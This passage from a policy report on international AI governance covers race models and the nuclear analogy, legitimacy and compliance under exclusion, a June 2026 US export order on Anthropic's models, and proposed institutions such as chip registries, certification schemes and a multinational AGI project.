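and the leader can be no safer than that without risking defeat. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. With a lead of 0.4 as well, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

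In this model, sharing the gains from AI reduces the danger because the loser has less to fear, but sharing the technology increases it if the lead narrows while both teams keep racing. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology can instead lead the laggard to stop racing. The right choice for the United States and China depends on whether a deal would end the weaker side's programme. If it wouldn't, promising to share the gains would be safer than sharing the technology, though the weaker side might not believe the promise.

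The models also differ on the effects of openness. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, teams that know more about one another's capabilities take more risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that such information can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether states learn that they are close or far apart in capability. In Stafford and Trager's model, states can sustain an agreement because they see enough of each other's behaviour to punish a breach. Publishing a list of each side's training runs might therefore intensify a race before an agreement but help enforce one afterwards.

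### What carries over to AI

Many researchers doubt that nuclear history is a good guide to AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use the comparison and collected the main objections to it. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI development is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of it. AI also changes quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

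Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show which policies are unlikely to work. That defence is reasonable, but it supports using nuclear history for warnings more than as a template. Governments could separate reactors from bombs fairly well by controlling enrichment and reprocessing, but nobody has found an equivalent step that every dangerous use of AI requires.

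The record is most relevant to countries with some ability to build frontier AI and strong reasons to stay on good terms with a supplier. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are in roughly the position Sweden and Taiwan were once in. Reliable access to good models could persuade such a government against an expensive programme of its own. For that to happen, American and Chinese suppliers would have to agree on the conditions of access, which they do not at present, and keep the means of training frontier models to themselves.

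Kenya gives up little by exercising restraint, and nuclear history offers no evidence that it needs benefits in return. The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to Kenya's case. Its fund paid developing countries for specific costs that a common rule imposed on them, and those countries helped decide how to spend the money.

The United States and China would be the hardest countries to persuade with shared benefits. Civilian benefits did not persuade any major power to give up a weapon it still thought it needed under either the nuclear or the chemical treaty. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons spreading further. If that is right, American and Chinese leaders would first have to believe that they could not win an AI race safely. Shared benefits could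 then make an agreement easier to accept, especially for the side that was behind.

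## What exclusion does to legitimacy and compliance

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, they would need other governments to help enforce the limits. Malaysian customs officers would have to look for smuggled chips, Dutch officials refuse some sales of lithography machines, and cloud companies in Nairobi report suspicious customers. Many of these governments would have had no part in writing the rules, just as 118 countries were missing from all seven AI initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted. Critics of exclusive clubs predict that excluded governments will comply less.

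### How exclusion could weaken an agreement

Exclusion might weaken compliance in three ways. Officials in excluded countries may feel less bound by rules that other governments wrote. They may obey the rules but do nothing to help catch anyone who breaks them. Or they may look for another supplier, so that the next decision they can't influence does them less harm.

Lawyers and political theorists usually use "legitimacy" to mean the feeling of being bound by a rule. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), Thomas Franck wanted to explain why states obey most international rules although no world police force makes them. He argued that a rule has a "compliance pull" if governments believe it came about and operates through a proper process. The pull is stronger if the rule is clear, has a recognised pedigree, treats like cases alike and follows accepted procedures for making rules.

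Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), distinguish whether people believe an institution is legitimate from whether it is. They argue that a legitimate institution must avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives and keep to its own goals and procedures. It must also keep the consent of democratic states and give outsiders enough information to challenge what it does. Buchanan and Keohane don't require one vote per country, so a fairly small AI body could pass their test if it published its reasons and answered its critics.

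The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from who takes part in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from results. A Kenyan official might accept an AI body that prevents attacks on Kenyan banks, even if Kenya has no seat on it. But that official may stop accepting it after a year of poor results, whereas one who helped write the rules has some reason to wait for results to improve.

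The three effects can add up. In the earlier illustration, one state valued membership at 8 and its outside option at 1. It could gain 15 by cheating, but it complied because its average loss from cheating would have been 31.5. Suppose resentful officials elsewhere report fewer suspicious shipments, so the chance of detection falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Suppose also that the state finds another supplier, which raises the value of its outside option to 4.

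| Change | Chance of detection | Outside option | Expected loss from cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 | 31.5 | Complies |
| Less help with enforcement | 0.4 | 1 | 25.2 | Complies |
| Another supplier | 0.5 | 4 | 18 | Complies |
| Both | 0.4 | 4 | 14.4 | Cheats |

The agreement holds under either change alone but fails under both together. Legitimacy could then restore compliance. The state in the last row would comply if its officials thought it wrong to break the rule and would give up 0.6 or more to avoid doing so.

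### Compliance with easy rules

One can accept all this and still doubt that legitimacy matters much in practice. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known case for this doubt in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment and concluded that punishment was mostly unnecessary.

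Downs and his co-authors replied that many treaties require little. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements create larger gains from cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. A country with no nuclear programme complies perfectly with a promise not to build a bomb, but the promise may have changed nothing. Critics say the Pax Silica statement on AI is not binding, so the 35 economies that signed it will probably comply with it too.

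Research on currency rules shows how hard it is to tell whether joining an agreement makes governments more likely to comply. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund commitment not to restrict certain payments were less likely to restrict them than other governments were. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of the difference arose because governments already inclined to comply were more likely to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries and still found that signing had some effect. An AI agreement would raise the same problem, since governments that had a say in the rules would also tend to be those the rules suited.

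Experiments can avoid selection bias by assigning participation at random. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) had students play a game in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Groups voted on whether to penalise exploitation, and a computer then randomly decided whether to follow the vote or choose for them. The same penalty increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The researchers compared people who had voted the same way and could therefore show that the difference did not come only from who favoured the rule.

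Surveys suggest that the public also cares about procedure in international bodies. Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg (2019) gave people in four countries different descriptions of organisations dealing with economics, security and climate. Both the way an organisation made decisions and its results affected people's confidence in it. But in a large number of experiments on public decisions within countries, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found that people's willingness to accept a decision depended overwhelmingly on whether they liked the outcome.

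The experiments did not test foreign ministries, which have lawyers, intelligence reports and budgets to protect. The results make it plausible that having a say increases compliance a little when the stakes are moderate, but they give no reason to expect that a vote would persuade a government to accept a rule it considered disastrous.

### Indonesia's influenza samples

Indonesia is the clearest example of a country withholding cooperation because it thought the terms unfair. By early 2007 it had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Its laboratories had been sending virus samples to a World Health Organization (WHO) network, which used them to track mutations and prepare vaccines. Indonesia then learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. It stopped sending samples, arguing that the network had passed on its virus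 without consent and that Indonesians would probably be unable to afford or obtain the vaccine.

Indonesia had some leverage because scientists elsewhere needed current samples. Its concern about access to vaccines was also reasonable. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the early vaccine supply, and many donated doses reached poorer countries late.

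After four years of negotiations, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Laboratories share viruses with pandemic potential under a standard agreement. Companies that receive the viruses sign contracts with WHO, and vaccine makers must choose at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it and reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the laboratory network also pay half of its running costs, about $28 million a year.

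Indonesia was a voting member of WHO throughout, but it had no guaranteed benefit and no control over what others did with its samples. The settlement gave it some of both, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The case does show that a country can damage a shared system without breaking a treaty, by withholding something it used to give freely. The AI equivalent might be a government that stops reporting attacks or smuggled chips.

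WHO's members tried to extend the arrangement beyond influenza in the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO and donate at least half of that. Governments left the details of pathogen sharing to an annex, which they aimed to finish in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. The agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, so the dispute Indonesia raised can delay the whole treaty.

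### India and the nuclear suppliers

India sat on the committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty recognised a state as a nuclear power only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India called this discriminatory and never signed. It tested a device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998.

Resentment was only part of the reason. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later. A treaty with fairer wording would not have removed that threat.

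In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that recipients must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors and to maintain its moratorium on nuclear testing, but it kept its weapons. The exemption let India buy reactors and fuel that other countries had obtained only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

Treaty members could conclude from India's exemption that a country with a large enough market may eventually get the benefits on easier terms. China later supplied two more reactors to Pakistan, which was also outside the treaty, although China justified the sale by an older agreement. But no member left the treaty because of the exemption. Years of sanctions and restricted trade had also made India's route expensive, and few countries could have followed it.

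Discontent with the nuclear non-proliferation regime showed in the choices members still had, such as whether to accept new obligations. Brazil kept its existing commitments, but its national defence strategy of December 2008 ruled out accepting further non-proliferation obligations until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. AI rules will need frequent revision, so a similar reluctance to accept new obligations could do more harm than open defiance.

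### The order of 12 June 2026

The American order against Anthropic is the closest AI has come to a test of exclusion. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the company received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence and takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before providing Fable or Mythos to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice.

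Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was its power to require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to use the second against every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

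Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the order's legal basis at least plausible but the facts unclear. According to the government, Anthropic had refused to either fix a weakness that Amazon had reportedly found in Fable's safeguards or withdraw the model. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon operable. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours".

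Anthropic disputed both the danger and the decision to suspend access. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the technique involved asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. The company said that no safeguard in the industry was perfect, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

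Many security specialists sided with Anthropic. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order. SecurityWeek counted more than 100 signatories, including people from Adobe and Nvidia. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, and that the order took tools away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. They also asked for an open and scientific process for judging such risks.

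The order had little compliance pull by Franck's criteria. Nobody outside the government could read the standard behind it, and Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. The Pentagon had already broken with Anthropic in a separate dispute, which gave critics a reason to suspect a grudge. But officials may also have been sincerely alarmed. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a misguided response to a real security concern and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies.

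### The talks on trusted partners

Three days after the order, G7 leaders met in Evian, France, with AI already on the agenda. Several delegations discussed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick how "trusted partners" might get around the ban. European officials thought they already qualified. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying, "We are a trusted partner".

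French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). Euronext reported his argument that nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment. Sources quoted by The National presented the scheme as a way for the United States and Europe to stay ahead of China. These arguments appealed mostly to American interests and less to Europe's right to a say.

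In a joint statement on 17 June, G7 leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to assess the effects of frontier models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The leaders also agreed to share data and develop common methods for evaluating models, according to Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026). Neither account describes any agreed right of access.

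The phrase "trusted partners" appeared in a second letter from Commerce, on 26 June, which exempted certain partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Allies had hoped the phrase would cover them, but the first organisations approved were American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown.

Commerce ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied the department. The government could still restrict access. In the same week as the second letter, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request.

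The G7's digital ministers returned to the subject on 20 October. They considered a high-level group to coordinate their responses to frontier AI but did not decide to create one, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). They favoured using existing bodies, such as the Hiroshima Process, through which AI developers voluntarily report on their safety practices.

Kenya's experience suggests that being invited to these meetings does not guarantee a say in them. It was invited as a guest to some discussions at Evian. In October the hosts invited Kenya, Brazil, Egypt, India and South Korea to the session on protecting young people online, while the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, discussed AI security without them.

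### What governments said and what they did

In response to the shutdown, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals in Britain had lost a model they were testing. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, published the claim that European and Asian customers were now turning to less erratic suppliers.

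The record of what governments did is less dramatic.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Relation to the order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | European Commission proposes a package on technological sovereignty | Earlier | Bracy |
| Week of 8 June | Canada publishes an AI strategy that stresses sovereignty | Same week, so prepared earlier | Bracy |
| June | French domestic intelligence agency announces that it will replace the American company Palantir with a French one | Cause unclear | German Marshall Fund |
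| 17 June | Macron promises more money for French AI | Response, but only a promise | Newsday |
| Late June | EU and several European governments join Pax Silica | Closer cooperation with Washington | Axios |
| 1 July | Commission hopes to intensify talks on access to Mythos | Seeks the same supplier | Axios |
| July | Commission publishes a plan that includes secure access to advanced AI | Later, but access was already an issue | German Marshall Fund |

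The two steps attributed to Axios come from its *Trump puts allies on notice*. The dates of the other steps affect how to interpret them. The Commission and Canada were already worried about dependence before Anthropic received the letter. The German Marshall Fund treats the French agency's change of supplier, and a similar change by Germany's domestic intelligence service, as signs of Europe's new direction. They may be, but Palantir sells data analysis software, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a replacement within two weeks of an unrelated shutdown.

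Bitter also lists programmes meant to make G7 members less dependent on the United States. The EU's InvestAI dates from February 2025 and France's PROQCIMA, a quantum computing programme, from 2024, so neither can be a reaction to the order. The order may still help their supporters defend the budgets.

The EU's decision to join Pax Silica fits the simple prediction worst. Europe had just lost access to two American models without being consulted, and it responded by joining an American-led group on chips and minerals. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere described this attitude to Axios, saying governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

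Rival suppliers tried to profit from the shutdown, but their advertising doesn't show that they won customers. Kenya joined China's new AI organisation in July, but China had proposed it a year earlier, and members didn't have to give up American models. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* is probably right that strict controls encourage buyers to accept inferior alternatives, which then improve. That effect would take longer to show up in government contracts than the few months since June.

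The order was also a mild test of exclusion. It lasted 18 days and affected models that most customers had barely begun to use, while Anthropic's other models stayed available. American users lost access along with foreign ones. Allies had signed no AI agreement that they could have broken in protest. The episode offers some evidence about trust and the search for other suppliers, but almost no direct evidence about compliance.

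### How far a country can build its own

A government that wants to leave needs an alternative. In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey examine the options for countries without a frontier developer and conclude that almost none could train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

Cost is the main obstacle. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cost of the largest training runs has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a country spending $500 million on training this year would need to spend nearly $7 billion three years from now to keep its place. Growth may slow as power and capital run short, but the country would also need researchers whom the leading companies pay very well.

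Heavy spending on AI has not made wealthy countries independent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and accepted limits on cooperation with China to get them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that builds its own data centre to avoid depending on an American cloud can therefore end up depending on American chips.

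Britain has strong researchers and a close alliance with Washington, but British users lost access to Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else. Britain committed £2 billion to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its best-known AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

More modest kinds of independence are within reach, and Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for them.

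| What a country could have | Rough cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres that run open or licensed models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign hosted model |
| Open models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Neglect by the world market |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use available models |
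| Control over data and legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |

Kenya might manage a small version of this, perhaps with its neighbours. It already has a plan for a geothermal-powered data centre campus, though with foreign partners and hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, the hardware alone would cost about $2.6 million.

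Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of open models on their own computers in case the US or China later restricts access to the models. But a stored copy would become outdated, which matters most for defence against new attacks.

The study acknowledges that it generalises from one shutdown and that much of its evidence comes from consultancies and companies rather than academic research. The fallback also looks better now than it did in the study, which reports that in July Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. By December its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was roughly level with Mythos 5.

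Satellite navigation may be the best guide to where exclusion leads. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. European countries remained American allies and went on using GPS, but they wanted a backup and could build one without disobeying anyone.

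Exclusion is unlikely to make most countries break quickly with the main supplier. A poor country may comply because it has no alternative, and the supplier could mistake this for consent. The country might stop complying once a good enough open model became available.

### Telling lost legitimacy from self-interest

A government has reason to insure itself against a cut-off whether or not it thinks the cut-off was wrongful. To find out whether legitimacy matters separately, researchers would need cases in which governments' access to AI changes without a change in their say in how it is governed, or the reverse.

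| Observation | What self-interest predicts | What lost legitimacy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier guarantees access but offers no say | The search for alternatives slows, and help with enforcement resumes | Officials remain reluctant to help |
| A supplier consults a country but guarantees nothing | Little changes | Officials help more |
| A rule costs an excluded country almost nothing | It complies | It delays or refuses anyway |
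| A body decides against one of its own members | The member complies only if that pays | It complies more readily than an outsider facing the same cost |

These predictions don't cleanly separate self-interest from other motives, because a selfish government also values a vote, which it can use to protect its future access. Consultation without a veto is a better test, since it gives a country a hearing but little power. But it still has a practical benefit, because officials who hear about a control in advance have time to prepare for it.

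The known events of June 2026 fit self-interest better than a loss of legitimacy. European governments asked for access, looked for ways to protect themselves and kept cooperating where it suited them. But some officials also raised concerns beyond access. The Commission objected to discrimination against allies and insisted that EU law was not negotiable. According to Axios, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted partners to be part of the process so that they could apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

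The next American restriction could provide a better test if Washington warned some governments beforehand and left others to learn of it from the news. Researchers could then compare how quickly each group's officials answered requests to trace chips or investigate illegal resellers, before and after the restriction. The countries compared would need to have lost similar access and to have similar alternatives. If the governments that got no warning became slower to help, even with requests that took little effort, that would be evidence that exclusion weakens compliance. If both groups behaved alike once access returned, a reliable contract would probably do more for enforcement than a say in decisions.

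## Institutions that would combine access, sharing and control

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help verify that states follow them, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The President of Finland published it on 21 September 2026. Kenya was among the countries that supported it, and its president, William Ruto, signed it. The signatories also want companies to test frontier models before release and let independent experts evaluate them, and governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

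They hope to do this "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they promise no chips, models or money. The closest they come to offering a benefit is a commitment that every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

The signatories represent Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries instead of 20 and listed the main absentees as the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

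The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are far apart on global AI governance. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States has made only a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. By contrast, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by Chinese and foreign experts for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a UN-centred system and criticises export controls for leaving less room to cooperate.

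In November, Guterres requested a common framework within a year. His request covers many of the same issues as the Call for Control. allAfrica lists six elements, including common approaches to testing, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can implement the measures. The framework would not be a treaty or regulation, so it could not oblige a government to admit inspectors.

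The Call for Control remains open to new signatures, but by early December its signatories do not appear to have begun negotiating an institution. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles.

None of these initiatives settles who would vote in a new institution or what would happen to a country that broke its rules. Researchers have developed several more detailed designs, which differ on what members share, who votes, how to detect diversion (the use of AI or chips for a forbidden purpose), what happens after a breach, and what non-members get.

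### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) bases its proposal mainly on the governance of aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national regulators, but relies on its member states to ground airlines. The United States, for example, can ban the airlines of a country whose regulator falls short of the standards, which gives that country's government a strong reason to bring the regulator up to standard.

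An International AI Organization would audit countries in the same way. To earn a certificate, a country would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. The board would include states with frontier developers, states without them, and technical and civil society experts.

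Punishing a country that breaks the rules normally takes a new political decision, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade limits themselves a condition of certification. Every certified country would then already have the limits in its laws, and they would apply unless a government acted to lift them. But if one very large market left the scheme, other countries might weaken their own laws to keep trading with it.

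Kenya could join without building an expensive regulator. If Kenya asked, the organisation would monitor companies there, but Kenyan courts would still impose the penalties. Outside inspection might also reassure Kenya's trading partners. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's work to lift inspection, where an inspector's notice is more convincing than one from the building's owner.

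There is some evidence that countries change their laws to keep access to markets. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls, reported that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. It's much harder to tell whether money laundering fell. An AI organisation could likewise certify a country's laws as good while dangerous work continued there.

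Import limits would also be harder to enforce on AI than on aircraft. Airport staff know which airline is landing, but a customs officer can't tell which model was used to write the software in a phone. The limits would probably work only for AI services and for large companies that can document their suppliers.

Compute thresholds need frequent revision too. Trager and colleagues use 10²⁴ training operations as an example of a licensing threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer in December 2026 could match a September 2023 model of that size with about 3 × 10²² operations. The organisation would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability, and would then have to monitor many more developers.

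### Inspecting projects and tracking chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, inspect individual companies and data centres, and promote access to AI. The benefits could include training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good.

Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Chip sales give the sellers lasting influence because chips quickly go out of date and countries can't stockpile future generations. The agreement would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and no ordinary ones, so a country outside it could still buy phones and laptops.

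To detect diversion, the members would give each advanced chip a unique number and record every transfer in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start the registry. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible.

Auditors wouldn't need to count every chip. Suppose a data centre should have 10,000 chips and smugglers have taken 500, or 5%. An auditor who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 are missing, the chance is 26%. But if a smuggler took 50 chips from each of 20 such data centres to get 1,000, auditors who checked 60 at each centre would almost certainly find at least one missing. Random audits are good at catching diversion on the scale that frontier training needs, provided that the registry is complete and nobody can forge the numbers.

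An inspector could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within five milliseconds can be at most 750 kilometres away. Similar challenges could reveal a secret training run, because a busy chip would not answer in time, and the inspector would learn nothing about the content of its work.

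A country that broke the rules would get no new advanced chips until it complied again. Belfield also mentions chips that slow down or stop unless an outside party keeps renewing their permission to run. Such chips would make the penalty immediate, but they would also let foreigners shut down computers that a country had bought partly to avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, without China. He answers the charge of antagonism by arguing that existing export controls already cut China off, while the agreement would offer it a way back in. The allies would face economic costs too. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) argues that American chip controls burden allied economies unevenly and that Washington must compensate for this if it wants the controls to last.

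### A frontier project with many owners

Several governments could instead own the leading AI project together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, looks to the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI as good as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.)

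The United States could have built the satellite network alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days so that the Europeans could not block a decision forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information.

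Washington got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The final agreements, in force from 1973, limited the American share to 40%.

MacAskill adapted this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and pay one or more companies to do the training within it. Other countries and large companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

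| Shareholder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that have agreed to stop frontier training | 10% |
| Later members and investors | 23% |

The United States could decide most questions alone, but releasing model weights, deploying a model or choosing its basic values would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block these decisions. If countries held all the shares, the United States would need at least another 14.7% of the vote to reach two-thirds.

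Countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would also share the 10%, half divided equally and half by population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, Kenya would own roughly 0.065% of the project and receive about $65 million of every $100 billion it paid out. A board seat would require more than 1%, so India would be near that threshold and Kenya far below it. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

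Half the data centres would be in the United States, and MacAskill proposes two protections against an American takeover. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could decrypt without six founders' consent. These protections may work against a gradual takeover, but they would be weaker if American officials copied the unencrypted weights during use and then seized the data centres. The comparison with satellites is also imperfect, because armed forces built separate satellite systems, while an AI project with a true monopoly would have to control military development as well.

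*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes stricter alternatives, including one that would allow only a Multinational AGI Consortium to train models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Another would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the same monopoly above 10²³. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so either limit would have prevented any company from training it. MacAskill considers a UN-run project more legitimate than his own plan and more likely to include China, but less feasible. He also worries that his plan would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would, and he favours it only tentatively.

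### Hosted access with a written guarantee

The order of June 2026 led to a more modest proposal, an explicit exemption for allies. Australian experts asked their government to seek one the day after the order, in an *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026). The Commerce Department had given Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered Mythos to the European Union in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost the offer within days.

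Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate standing assurances like those they use for supplies of energy and weapons. The supplier country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its partners in advance, exempt allies and provide remedies if it broke these commitments. Woodward and Rogoyski also want customers to have the right to buy a fallback. National cybersecurity agencies and operators of vital services would keep their access even if the public lost it.

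This would need no new organisation and no vote. The provider already watches accounts for misuse and can suspend them. Under this arrangement, the provider could also be in breach.

A guarantee could also give the customer more reason to obey the rules. In the earlier illustration, a one-in-ten yearly chance of an arbitrary cut-off lowered the expected loss from cheating to 14.9, slightly less than the gain of 15. If a guarantee reduced that chance to one in fifty, the expected loss would rise to 26.2, so the state would comply.

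The promise has to come from a government. Anthropic could offer Kenya a contract with six months' notice, but it would still have to obey a lawful order from the US government. Buying through a different cloud company wouldn't help, because the order in June applied to the developer, and customers of the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

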